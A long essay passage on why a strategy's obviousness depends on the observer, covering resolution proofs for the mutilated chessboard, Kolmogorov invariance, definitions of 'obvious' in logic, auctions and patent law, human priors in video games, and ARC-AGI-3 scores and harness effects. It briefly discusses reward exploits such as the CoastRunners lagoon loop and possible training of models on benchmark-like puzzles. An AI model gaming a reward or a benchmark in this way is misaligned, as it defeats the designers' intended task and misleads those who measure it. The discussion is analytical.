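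Better guidance would not have been enough for these solvers as long as they used their usual form of reasoning, which is based on resolution. Resolution is a rule that combines two clauses. From "A or B" and "not A or C", for example, it derives "B or C". A resolution proof of impossibility applies the rule until it reaches a contradiction. In 2001, Dantchev and Riis confirmed a 35-year-old conjecture of McCarthy's in *“Planar” tautologies, hard for Resolution*. They proved that on a board of 2n × 2n squares every such proof has a size of at least 2^Ω(n), so the size grows exponentially with the side of the board. Alekhnovich (2004) also proved an exponential bound in *Mutilated chessboard problem is exponentially hard for resolution*.

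Dantchev and Riis treat a proof as a game. An Adversary falsely claims to have covered the board, and a Prover tries to expose the lie by asking about one domino position at a time. She may forget earlier answers, but she needs a list that gives her next move in every situation she could meet. The length of this list corresponds to the size of the proof. The Adversary divides the board into small zones and chooses at random how to cover each one. Dantchev and Riis show that, to win, the Prover must at some point hold answers from a number of zones proportional to n. Each of these answers has a limited chance of agreeing with the Adversary's random choice, so any one situation on her list fits an exponentially small share of the possible games, and she needs an exponentially long list to be sure of winning them all.

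This result holds for every order of search and therefore for every prior. A solver that never took a wrong step would still have to write an exponentially long proof. In *Apply All, Prove Once*, Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026) report that Kissat, a standard SAT solver, produces a proof of more than 65 million clauses for the 20 × 20 board.

The proof becomes short if the rules also allow new variables defined in terms of the old ones. Bryant and colleagues use such variables to build counters. At each boundary between two columns, a counter adds up the weights of the dominoes that cross it and keeps the remainder after division by three. The weights alternate between 1 and 2 from square to square, as the colours do. The remainder starts at 2 and stays the same from one column to the next, which leads to a contradiction at the last column. These proofs stay below a million clauses for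 boards up to about 140 × 140.

The researchers then added lemmas that the proof establishes once and reuses, such as one showing that the remainder is preserved across any strip of columns of a given width. With these lemmas, the largest board provable within a million clauses grew to 318 × 318, and dividing the strips into smaller tiles raised it to 384 × 384. People designed the counters and lemmas, so these figures show how short a proof becomes with the right abstractions, but they don't show how hard the abstractions are to find.

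An abstraction helps only an observer whose reasoning steps can use it. Heule and colleagues point out that the encoding can include the colours of the squares, by requiring at least one domino on every square of one colour and at most one on every square of the other. Even then, the problem remains hard for resolution, but it becomes easy for cutting planes, a method that reasons with inequalities and can therefore count.

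Another short argument swaps dominoes instead of colouring squares. Two stacked horizontal dominoes cover the same four squares as two vertical dominoes side by side. If any complete covering contained the horizontal pair, swapping in the vertical pair would give another complete covering, so a search can ignore every arrangement with the horizontal pair. Ruling out this pattern and one similar pattern everywhere on the board makes the rest of the problem easy. With a proof system that permits such swaps, Heule and colleagues needed only 7,598 proof steps for the 20 × 20 board.

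The researchers noticed the argument when some unusually short clauses stood out in proofs from an experimental solver, which was not especially good at the problem. For the final proofs, they wrote a separate tool to produce the first part, which rules out the two patterns, and used a SAT solver for the rest. Still, they conclude that computers should look for their own short arguments instead of imitating human ones. An observer who thinks in colours and one who thinks in exchanges could each find an easy proof and be surprised by the other's.

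People do not always notice the colours either. Psychologists class the puzzle as an insight problem, one that people often solve only after changing how they think about it. Kaplan and Simon (1990) nevertheless explained people's performance on it as a kind of search, in which rules of thumb narrow the possibilities. *What makes an insight problem?* says that such accounts generally fail to explain insight, but calls their work an exception.

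Experience with the right concept can make a solution easier to find. In *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019), chess players solved the puzzle more often than people who did not play chess, but reported a weaker "Aha!" experience. On a puzzle about eight coins, for which chess knowledge is useless, the two groups had similar difficulty and similar feelings of insight. This makes it less likely that the chess players were simply better at puzzles. *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable* attributes the result to chess players being better able to predict what the solution will look like, which makes it more obvious and less surprising to them.

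### How far two languages can disagree

The chessboard seems to support the strong form of the thesis, because a change of vocabulary turns a hopeless search into an easy one. The invariance theorem, a standard result about Kolmogorov complexity, seems to count against it. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and the theorem shows that the choice of programming language can change this length by only a limited amount.

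The proof starts with two universal languages, U and V, each able to express any computation. Because U is universal, it can express an interpreter that runs any program written in V. If the interpreter is c bits long, placing it in front of a V-program gives a U-program that does the same thing and is c bits longer. The shortest description of anything in U is therefore at most c bits longer than its shortest description in V. The same argument works in the other direction with an interpreter for U written in V, and we can let c be the length of the longer interpreter. This c depends on the two languages, not on what they describe.

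A difference of 1,000 bits hardly matters for something whose shortest description is a million bits long, but in Levin's universal search every extra bit doubles the search time. Adding c bits can therefore multiply that time by 2^c, before counting the time the interpreter takes. A difference of 20 bits makes the search about a million times as long. The gap between DreamCoder's ten minutes and the estimated 10^72 years is a factor of about 2^255, and 255 bits is about as much information as 32 characters of plain text.

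The theorem doesn't guarantee much agreement about which strategies are easier to find, either. Suppose strategy A has a shorter description than B in one language. In the other language, A's description may be up to c bits longer and B's up to c bits shorter, so A is certain to stay shorter only if the original difference was more than 2c bits. If c were only ten bits, B would have to be at least a million times as hard to find as A before the theorem ruled out a reversal. A real interpreter is likely to be much longer than ten bits.

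This is a worst case, and two particular languages may agree much more closely about the strategies that matter in a task. Showing that they do would require separate evidence about those languages and strategies. The theorem makes description length nearly objective for very long descriptions, but searching for strategies that long is hopeless in any language.

### A prior for every strategy

A sceptic may object that the relativity of obviousness is true but trivial. For any single strategy, we can invent an observer whose prior gives it a probability of 99 percent. We could then explain every surprising exploit after the event by crediting the agent with a prior that favoured it, so saying that the strategy was obvious to the agent would seem to add nothing to the fact that the agent found it.

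No prior can make every strategy obvious, because probabilities add up to one. At most k distinct strategies can each have a probability of 1/k or more. For example, there are 4,096 possible plans of twelve steps with two options at each step. Whatever the prior, an observer who guesses can reach at most 1,000 of these plans in an average of 1,000 attempts or fewer, so at least 3,096 take longer. An observer who works through an ordered list faces the same kind of limit, because only 100 strategies can be among the first 100.

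A claim that an agent has a certain prior could therefore be false. If the prior makes some strategies easier for the agent to find, it must make others harder, and we can check whether it does. The claim is most useful when we state the prior before seeing what the agent does, or measure it from the agent's other behaviour. The chess players are a small example. Their knowledge of coloured squares explains their success on the chessboard, and it also correctly predicts that they would have no advantage with the coins.

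The limit is less strict than it sounds. It applies to strategies that exclude one another, so an observer can still give a high probability to a broad description such as "some way of cheating". If there are only a few strategies, all of them may be easy to find. An observer may also make a new idea more probable by taking probability from millions of plans that would never have worked, and nobody would notice the loss. The sum of the probabilities limits how many strategies can be obvious, but it doesn't determine which ones.

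A similar limit applies to subgoals. Orseau and colleagues consider a tree with two branches at every node and *q* clues, counting the starting position as one. Each clue after the first lies at most *a* steps below another clue, and the solution is equally likely to be any node at most *a* steps below a clue. They prove that every search algorithm must visit at least (*q* + 1) × 2^(*a*−1) nodes on average, even if it knows in advance where all the clues are. With ten clues and *a* = 20, that is about 5.8 million nodes. An algorithm that favours one position could find a solution there almost at once, but it would take longer on average when the solution is elsewhere.

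### What belongs to the task

Even if an observer can choose any prior and invent any concept, the task still determines part of a strategy's difficulty. A task comes with an interface, the set of actions it accepts and the observations and rewards it returns, and the agent can't choose that interface. An agent in CoastRunners can form the idea of following the course, but it can't add a button to the game that does so.

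Under a fixed interface, a strategy requires the same minimum number of actions from every agent. An agent with the idea of a lap still has to press the keys one by one to complete it, but its prior determines how much each additional press adds to the search.

Feedback works in much the same way. The scoring rule in CoastRunners is the same for every player, so any agent that learns only from the score will be rewarded early for hitting targets. An agent with its own subgoals may notice that it has completed half a lap and use that to guide its search, but it must already have that ability.

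Some strategies are also easier to check than others. The value of the loop in the lagoon was soon visible in the score, whereas the value of Move 37 became clear only about a hundred moves later. An observer with a good enough model of the game could judge the move sooner, but agents that can only play on to see the result all have to wait equally long.

The chessboard is a harder case. An observer restricted to resolution needs the long proof, whatever its prior. But the restriction comes from the solver's way of reasoning, since the puzzle allows anyone to count colours. Whether a cost counts as part of the task can therefore depend on whether the observer can change its own reasoning steps. An agent usually can when it thinks about a game, but not when it acts in the game.

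Almost any strategy could come first for one observer and millionth for another, as the strong form of the thesis holds, but it does not follow that difficulty depends entirely on the observer. The interface also sets minimum lengths, rewards some strategies earlier than others and makes some easier to check. The moderate form of the thesis holds if we add that the order of difficulty is stable only among observers who have similar priors and abstractions and use the same interface. A designer can reasonably expect agents that start with almost no knowledge and choose one elementary action at a time to find short exploits with quick rewards first. For an agent that starts with many concepts, a long exploit may be only a few steps away, so the designer needs to know which concepts the agent has.

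## Definitions of "obvious" in logic, economics and patent law

Logicians, economists and patent lawyers have all needed a definition of "obvious" they could apply case by case. Each group imagined a reasoner with particular limits and called obvious whatever that reasoner could work out. The limits differ considerably between fields, so something can be obvious under one definition but not another.

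### Steps that a proof may leave out

A proof with every step written out is very long. *Checking proofs*, by Alama and Kahle, gives an elementary fact about sets that takes three steps to prove in Mizar, a system for writing proofs that a computer can check. Proving it took more than 40 lines in a textbook system where each use of a rule gets its own line. Human authors skip most of those lines as obvious, so a checker that accepts proofs written the way people write them needs a rule for which gaps it will fill.

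The logician Martin Davis proposed such a rule in "Obvious Logical Inferences" (1981). As Alama and Kahle restate it, a conclusion follows obviously from some premises if it has a proof that applies each general premise to at most one case. The rest of the proof may use only simple logic.

Suppose we know that zero is a number and that the successor of any number (the next one up) is a number. The step to "one is a number" is obvious because it applies the general premise only once, to zero. The step to "two is a number" is not obvious by this test, because it applies the premise twice, first to zero and then to one. An author can still prove it by first writing "one is a number" on a separate line.

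Davis's limit keeps the checker's search small. If each of three general premises might apply to ten cases, a checker that may use each premise at most once has 11³ = 1,331 selections to consider. If it could use any combination of the thirty applications, it would have 2³⁰, or about a billion. Some limit is necessary because a checker with unlimited time would accept the fundamental theorem of calculus as an obvious consequence of the axioms of set theory.

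In 1987, Piotr Rudnicki pointed out problems with Davis's definition and proposed another. He compared using a checker to a discussion in which one person admits to not seeing why a conclusion follows, then agrees after hearing more explanation. A step that a checker rejects may still be valid.

Davis's definition restricts only how often the reasoner applies general premises. It doesn't limit the work of combining statements about particular cases, and Alama and Kahle object that a contradiction hidden in a large, complex set of such statements therefore counts as obvious. For example, the usual encoding of the mutilated chessboard consists entirely of statements about particular squares and dominoes, so by this definition it is obvious that the dominoes can't cover the board, even though the standard solvers need an exponentially long proof.

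The definition also misses distinctions that people make easily. *Observations on Cognitive Judgments* (McAllester, 2004) notes that anyone who knows the rules of chess finds it obvious that a king can reach every square of an empty board. A knight can too, but that isn't obvious. Both facts fail Davis's test if the premises are just the rules for how the pieces move, because reaching a distant square means applying the same rule several times.

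Mizar's checker follows a similar idea but is stricter in places. Alama (2012), in *Escape to Mizar from ATPs*, gives a step that it rejects. In words, suppose that every lodger keeps a dog, and that if any lodger keeps a dog then nobody does. It follows that if there is a lodger, nobody keeps a dog. This takes one application of resolution, the rule that the chessboard solvers used. Alama says that the step needs more than one case of a premise, but applying each premise once, to the same lodger, seems to be enough. The checker may reject the step because it can use only one general premise at a time. Alama and Kahle describe another rejected step that the checker accepts once it can use two.

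The designers of the Mizar checker wanted it to accept steps that are neither too strong nor too simple for people, according to TPTP's *Mizar Proof Structure*. But *Improving legibility of natural deduction proofs is not trivial* (2014) reports that the checker often rejects steps that proof writers find obvious and accepts steps that they don't.

### Choices in an auction

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, everyone submits a secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding exactly what the object is worth to you is a dominant strategy, which means it does at least as well as any other strategy whatever the other bidders do. For example, if the object is worth $10 to you and you bid $11, the extra dollar changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $10 and $11, and then you pay more than the object is worth to you.

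In an ascending clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, who wins at the current price. Choosing when to quit amounts to choosing a bid, so economists treat the two auctions as strategically equivalent as long as each bidder simply picks a price at which to quit. Yet people in laboratories play the dominant strategy much more often when there is a clock. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a definition that separates the two. A strategy S is obviously dominant if, for every alternative S′ and at every point where the two could first part,

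best possible payoff from S′ ≤ worst possible payoff from S.

Suppose you value the object at $10 and the clock price is $6. If you quit, you get nothing. If you stay and plan to quit at $10, the worst outcome is also nothing. Once the price is above $10, quitting gives you nothing and staying can't give you anything better. The dominant strategy therefore passes the test at every price. In the sealed-bid auction, you choose between the two plans when you submit your bid. A bid of $10 might lose and earn you nothing, while a bid of $11 might win at a price of $3 and earn you $7, so bidding your value fails the test.

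Li proves that a strategy passes this test exactly when a reasoner with a particular limitation can recognise it as dominant. This reasoner knows every outcome that could follow from each of his plans, but he can't compare the plans case by case. He can't work out that if a bid of $11 would win the object at $8, a bid of $10 would also win it at $8. For all he can tell, the winner might pay the third-highest bid, and then it could be worth bidding above his value.

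Li tested the definition on 144 students in groups of four. He measured the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which is zero if everyone plays the dominant strategy. In the first five rounds, the average gap was $8.04 with sealed bids and $3.19 with the clock. The gaps shrank with practice but were still $4.99 and $1.77 in the last five rounds. By comparison, the winner could expect a profit of only about $4 with correct play.

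Another of Li's games required almost no calculation and had no clock. Four players could see four cash prizes, each worth at most $1.25. In one version, each player submitted a ranking of the prizes, and a computer went through the players in order of priority, giving each the highest-ranked prize still available. The dominant strategy was to rank the prizes from most money to least, but 29 percent of the rankings contained errors. In the other version, the players took turns picking a prize. The outcome differed from the one dominant play would have produced in 36 percent of games with rankings and 7 percent of games with turns.

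These results bear on the claim that obviousness belongs to a strategy. The two auctions offer essentially the same strategies and payoffs, and Li drew players for both from the same student population, yet the best strategy was much easier to find in one than in the other. The difference must therefore come from the interface, not from the strategy's payoff or the players' backgrounds.

Li's definition may still give the wrong reason for the difference in errors between the two auction formats. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, discusses a later experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, who added an auction in which people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a rising clock carry it out. Watching the clock removed about half the difference, although people had already bid and the auction still did not meet Li's definition. Being able to bid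 as the clock rose, which makes the strategy obviously dominant, accounted for only another 12 percent, and that effect was not statistically significant. Most of the rest came from seeing rivals drop out. Zhang suggests that the clock draws attention to the comparison between neighbouring bids, but acknowledges that bidders may simply have learned from the feedback.

### How far ahead a player plans

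If White can force a win in chess, a winning strategy is obvious by Li's definition, because it guarantees the best possible result and so no alternative can beat its worst outcome. Pycia and Troyan (2023) point out in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design* that nobody finds such a strategy obvious. Li's reasoner can't compare cases, but he can plan all his own future moves and trust himself to carry them out.

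Pycia and Troyan also limit how far ahead a player can plan. She plans only her next k moves after the current one, and an action counts as simple only if it is at least as good as the alternatives no matter what happens after those moves, including what she does herself. When k is infinite, this is Li's definition. A winning strategy for White in chess is not simple when k = 1, because a good move now can still lead to a loss if White blunders later.

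In the clock auction, k = 1 is enough. At $6 the bidder can plan to stay now and quit at the next price, which does no worse than quitting at once. At k = 0 she can't count on quitting later. For all she knows, she will go on bidding to $30, so the worst outcome of staying is a loss. A shop that offers the object at a fixed price of $8 is simple enough even at k = 0, since the customer has only one decision to make. Requiring rules this simple limits what designers can use, since Pycia and Troyan show that the range of possible rules is wider when players can plan further ahead.

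Restricting foresight doesn't solve every problem of this kind. Zhang notes that Sudoku passes even at k = 0. If only a correct grid counts, the worst outcome after a right digit is failure, which is no worse than the best outcome after a wrong digit, so the right digit always passes. The test compares outcomes but doesn't measure how hard it is to find the right digit.

Zhang also gives an easy game that fails. Two players each pick a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number plus, say, twenty times the other player's. Picking 10 is clearly best, since raising your number by one always earns you one more. The game fails because 10 can earn as little as 10, if the other player picks 0, while 9 can earn as much as 209, if the other player picks 10. Zhang proposes testing instead whether a player who keeps switching to a better neighbouring strategy always ends at a dominant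 one. The number game passes this test, but Sudoku fails because a grid with two mistakes is still wrong after one is corrected. This test comes closer to measuring the effort of searching, since it depends on whether each step gives useful feedback. The paper is preliminary, and Zhang has not yet run the proposed experiment.

### Inventions and the ordinary engineer

Under United States law, an inventor can't patent something that would have been obvious, before the filing date, to "a person having ordinary skill in the art". Examiners and judges assume that this imaginary person knows all the relevant earlier work in the field but has only ordinary inventiveness.

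In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), a dispute over a car's accelerator pedal, the Supreme Court said that a person of ordinary skill can fit known pieces together and isn't an automaton. If engineers have a known need and a finite number of identified, predictable solutions, trying those solutions may well be obvious. A year later, in *Ortho-McNeil v. Mylan*, the appeals court for patent cases read "finite" to mean small or easy to work through. That is close to a limit on how much search is required, although the court gave no figure.

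The statute also provides that how someone made an invention doesn't count against it. An inventor who succeeded on the first guess and one who spent ten years on failures face the same test, because the test depends on the imaginary person's search.

An examiner has to judge that search after reading the answer, which makes them prone to the same hindsight bias as the volunteers who saw the solutions to their word puzzles. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court allowed evidence that relies less on imagination, such as a long-felt but unmet need or others' failure to solve the problem. Failed attempts by competent people roughly indicate how hard the solution was to find for observers with similar training. But they can mislead if those people lacked money or a material that had only just become available.

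AI tools make it harder to say what a person of ordinary skill can do. In April 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office asked the public how the availability of these tools affects, or should affect, that assessment. If chemists in some field routinely use a program that screens a million compounds overnight, they may find it easy to work through that many options, and many more compounds would become obvious. The argument is weaker for a tool that only a few laboratories had before the filing date. It also assumes that the chemist would have thought to screen for the right property, which can be the hard part of an invention.

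### Where the definitions disagree

Each definition assumes that its reasoner already has some information. Davis's reasoner starts with the right premises because the proof already cites them, so a step can be obvious to check even if it took years to find. Li's reasoner knows every outcome each plan could lead to, and the patent examiner's imaginary engineer knows the field's earlier work. A calculation of how much search an observer needs must include the work of finding any of this information the observer lacks.

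The definitions also differ in whether learning changes what counts as obvious. Getting better at auctions doesn't change which strategies pass Li's test, and mathematical experience doesn't change which steps pass Davis's. However, adding a lemma to the premises of a proof can turn a long argument into a single obvious step. The standard in patent law rises as inventions in a field are published, because the imaginary engineer is assumed to know them all.

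These definitions can disagree about whether a Sudoku solution is obvious. By Li's definition it is, because a correct grid beats any other. By Davis's, it depends on how the puzzle is written down. If the rules are general premises, such as "no digit appears twice in a row", the solver has to apply them many times and the solution is not obvious. If every rule is written out separately for every cell, no general premise remains and the solution becomes obvious, although the puzzle is no easier. By the patent standard, a practised solver's routine methods would probably make the solution obvious, even if they took her an hour. She searches through few possibilities because those methods rule out most digits before she tries them, while someone who filled the cells at random would almost certainly never finish.

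## Tasks that people find obvious and trained systems do not

Each of those definitions makes an assumption about what its reasoner knows. In people, we can measure how much a piece of prior knowledge helps by removing it and seeing how much longer their search takes. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) did this with a small computer game in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*.

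The player uses the arrow keys to move a figure over platforms and ladders. To win, the figure has to pick up a key and then reach a door. Touching an angry pink creature, landing on spikes or falling off the bottom restarts the game, and the only reward comes at the end. The researchers recruited players online and asked them to finish as quickly as possible, but didn't explain the goal. The players knew what keys are for, so they hardly needed an explanation. They took 1.8 minutes on average.

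The researchers then redrew the game so that its pictures revealed less. The layout, the reward and the shortest route stayed the same, and 120 new people played each version.

One version replaced the objects with blocks of plain colour, and the average time rose to 4.3 minutes. In the original game nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but only 42 of the 120 players did so when both were blocks. Another version reversed the meanings: the creature and the spikes looked like coins and ice cream, the ladders looked like fire, and the key and the door looked like things to avoid. That version took 6.1 minutes, so a misleading prior slowed players more than having none. A player will try the right object fairly soon if it is one of several unknown blocks, but will probably leave it until last if it looks like spikes.

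Players who didn't know what the blocks meant could still see them and go to look. To remove that help, the researchers covered every space on the platforms with coloured blocks, most of which did nothing. The time rose to 7.7 minutes. The players had lost their subgoals because they no longer knew which places were worth reaching.

Two more versions concerned affordances, psychologists' term for what an object lets you do, such as climb it or stand on it. In the first, the researchers filled the empty space with textures like those of the platforms and ladders, so that players couldn't see where to walk. Players could still learn what one ladder looked like and recognise the rest. In the second, every platform and ladder looked different, so what a player learned about one didn't help with the others.

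These are the averages that Dubey and colleagues reported:

| Version of the game | Minutes | Deaths | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Meanings masked | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Affordances masked | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Meanings reversed | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Affordances and similarity masked | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
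| Meanings masked and objects hidden | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these visual cues masked | about 20 | about 40 | about 27,000 |

In the last version, players moved almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could solve the game only by memorising it. If the average covers only people who finished within the 30-minute limit, it understates the difficulty.

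Of these measures, the number of states visited comes closest to showing how much the players had to search. It rose about ninefold, or about three bits, when all the visual cues were gone. Much of what the players knew still applied, because things still fell down and the left arrow still moved the figure left. Turning the original game on its side, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the time to about three minutes. The researchers also tried a version that combined masked pictures with reversed gravity and scrambled keys. They found it extremely hard, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

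Dubey and colleagues rank the priors by importance, with objects first, then visual similarity, then meanings and affordances. They note that infants acquire them in roughly the same order. Two-month-old babies already expect objects to move as connected wholes, while the ability to tell a walkable step from a cliff emerges at around 18 months. The experiment is weak support for this parallel because it didn't isolate the top two priors. The version without objects also lacked meanings, and the version without similarity also lacked affordances. Hiding objects added 3.4 minutes to the time with meanings masked, and hiding similarity added 2.9 minutes to the time with affordances masked. The difference is small, and a game with more ladders might reverse it.

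### A learner that didn't need the pictures

Redrawing the game might simply have made it harder to see, so the researchers tested similar versions on a reinforcement learner. Because the full game was too large for the learners of 2018, the researchers built a smaller one. Two standard methods still did not come close to solving it in 10 million steps, so the test used a curiosity-driven learner, which also gets a reward for reaching situations it failed to predict, and this keeps it exploring.

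Masking meanings, objects or affordances made no significant difference to this learner. People also played this smaller game, in which a robot has to reach a princess. Forty people needed about 3,000 inputs on average for the original version, and another forty needed about 6,500 for a redrawn version. The learner needed about four million inputs for either version, so redrawing the game reduced people's advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold.

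The exception was visual similarity. When every platform and ladder looked different, the learner needed nearly twice as many steps. Its convolutional network applies the same small filters to every part of the picture, so what it learns about a texture in one place carries over to the same texture elsewhere. This design builds in the assumption that things that look alike behave alike, and the learner, like people, did worse when it couldn't rely on that assumption. An agent that starts "from scratch" can still have a prior, because its architecture makes some regularities easier to learn than others.

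The comparison has other limits. The main human experiment and the learner's tests used games of different sizes, so we can't compare the slowdowns directly. The learner's scores are averages over five successful runs, so they wouldn't show whether masking made failed runs more common, and five runs are enough to detect only a large difference. The check also measures only whether a redrawn picture is harder for a convolutional network to process. A screen full of coloured blocks may still tire or distract people, even if they lose no useful knowledge.

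The learner also used some of its four million inputs to learn to interpret the screen and control the figure, which people had learned to do years before they played. DreamCoder likewise found a sorting program quickly because it had already solved easier problems. The game study is good evidence that recognising a key shortens a person's search and doesn't help this learner, but it doesn't measure how much searching people did over a lifetime to get that advantage.

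### When people look in the wrong place

The same priors can keep people from finding a better strategy. Dubey and colleagues made another small game with a robot and a princess, and placed invisible extra rewards in the empty space. The thirty people who played it assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. Over thirty runs, an agent that pressed keys at random collected almost four times as much reward.

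The people here were in the same position as OpenAI's designers in the CoastRunners case. They had a sensible idea of what the game was about and acted on it at once, but the scoring rule gave more points for something else. The random agent had no concept of a princess, and it wandered for longer before ending the game, so it kept reaching rewards by chance.

Still, the random agent hadn't discovered a strategy, because its behaviour didn't change after it received a reward. It would do very badly at a task that needed a particular sequence of moves. The human players may not have been trying to collect rewards. The instructions in the main experiment were to finish quickly. If the players had the same instructions here, they were right to go straight to the princess, and the score measured something they hadn't been asked to do. A second round with a running total on the screen would have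 separated people who couldn't find the rewards from people who had no reason to look.

In 1942 Abraham Luchins produced this kind of blindness in people by asking them to measure out amounts of water with three jars. The first several problems all had the same roundabout solution of filling the second jar, then pouring from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice. A later problem had jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The same method works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but so does 23 − 3. Most people who had practised the long method kept using it, while most people without the practice saw the short one.

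Luchins's design has an advantage over the princess game because he gave people the prior himself, in a few minutes, and could compare them with others who hadn't received it. Karl Duncker's work on what he called functional fixedness relied instead on knowledge people already had. He asked them to attach candles to a door using objects that included tacks and small boxes. The solution is to tack the boxes to the door as shelves, and people found it less often when the boxes were full at the start. People tend to see a full box as a container, much as they see the mutilated chessboard as a problem about arranging dominoes.

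### Games that assume what small children know

Dubey and colleagues removed priors from a game that people already understood, while a more recent benchmark starts with a short list of permitted priors. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, to measure how efficiently people and AI systems learn unfamiliar tasks. Players see a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and take turns with a few keys or clicks. They receive no instructions, so they have to work out even the goal themselves.

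The permitted priors are what psychologists call core knowledge. This is the understanding that objects hold together, move and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical, that one thing can be inside another, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), children typically acquire this knowledge before the age of four, and all humans share it. The games contain no letters or numbers, no pictures of familiar things such as keys, and no conventions such as green for "go".

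The designers masked the meanings but left objects and physics in place, which probably favoured people. A language model has read about keys and doors many thousands of times, which would help it in the original platform game but not in one without keys. But writers have less reason to explain that an object still exists after it passes behind another. The Foundation wants to test reasoning rather than acquired knowledge, and core knowledge is a reasonable choice for comparing one person with another, but it isn't neutral for comparing people with machines.

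The Foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed all its levels on first sight and without help. In many games, six or more did so. Someone picked at random would often fail. OpenAI estimates from gameplay logs in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester scored 48 percent. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but its estimate is compatible with the Foundation's claim.

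The Foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 people and sent back those that too few could solve. It also required that a player choosing moves at random should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although introductory levels could be easier. This selection guaranteed a gap between people and uninformed search before any AI model had played. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it means the gap can't be used to estimate how often people find a task easier than machines do.

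Scores depend on how many actions a player takes compared with a fairly typical successful tester. If the tester needed ten actions for a level and the AI system needs 100, the system gets (10/100)², or 1 percent of the credit. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a system that completed only the first, using about 3.7 times as many actions as the tester, would score 0.5 percent. A system can therefore make some progress on the easy levels and still score very low.

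The benchmark counts moves in the game but not the reasoning between them, so it measures only part of the search. A model could evaluate a million plans, play the best one and get a full score.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best score among leading models was 0.50 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of the paper. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had earlier reported a best score of 0.37 percent, for a different model, when scores were measured against the second-best human tester instead of a mid-ranked one.

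This changed within six months. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that the record stood at 7.8 percent until July, when Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Foundation's Standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes the model's moves back. With another harness, the same model scored 99.9 percent.

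### Why the same model got two scores

The harnesses differed in what the model could remember. OpenAI had examined the official harness in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. OpenAI's models write out private reasoning before they answer, and the official harness discarded that reasoning after every move. The model kept only a record of its moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part, including what the model had seen in the early levels.

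OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's private reasoning between moves and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history instead of deleting its beginning. On the public games, which are easier than those in the official test, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

Astra's two headline scores reflect the same kind of difference. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to decide what to write in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use the memory features its developer designed for it. For Astra, these preserve hidden reasoning between moves and compact long histories. Astra scored 62.7 percent in the Standard harness at its highest reasoning setting, and 99.9 percent in the Provider Adapter harness at a lower setting.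 At that lower setting, it scored only 54.8 percent in the Standard harness, so the gap between harnesses at the same setting was wider than the gap between the headline scores.

The scores with reasoning switched off are odder. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapter with that setting, far above its best result in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, too, the model did better with reasoning off (35.2 percent) than with a little reasoning (17.5 percent). This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize hasn't confirmed this, and it wouldn't explain why the adapter still made so much difference.

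Astra had the same training in both harnesses, so its initial knowledge of objects and games can't explain the gap. An agent that forgets what it has tried has to make the same discoveries again. The early scores near zero therefore reflected both how much the models knew about the games and how much of their own experience they could keep, while people taking the test could remember what they had tried.

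In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one such harness, which researchers at Duke University built using three of the public games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1 percent with the harness. In another game, it scored zero with or without the harness. The researchers had given the model an approach that suited one kind of game and didn't help in the other.

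When Astra uses its own memory features, these tasks are no longer harder for it than for people, at least by the benchmark's measure. It used fewer actions than the typical successful human tester on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even after they could finish the games. Brute-force methods still do, but frontier models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as a person. But Astra's Standard run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or around $475 a game, while human testers received roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses.

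Astra's notes also described the games as few people would, in a kind of algebra with short symbols for the lengths of moving parts, the coordinates of controls and the order of planned moves. We can't be sure the notes reflect how it found its solutions. But if they do, two observers can find the same strategy easy while using quite different representations, and we can't detect that difference by counting actions.

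### Did the models learn the games or the benchmark?

The later models had another advantage over the first testers. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder suggests that the company may have trained the model on similar puzzles. Even if no one had seen the secret games, this training would give the model a prior for such games, much as years of playing gave Dubey's volunteers theirs.

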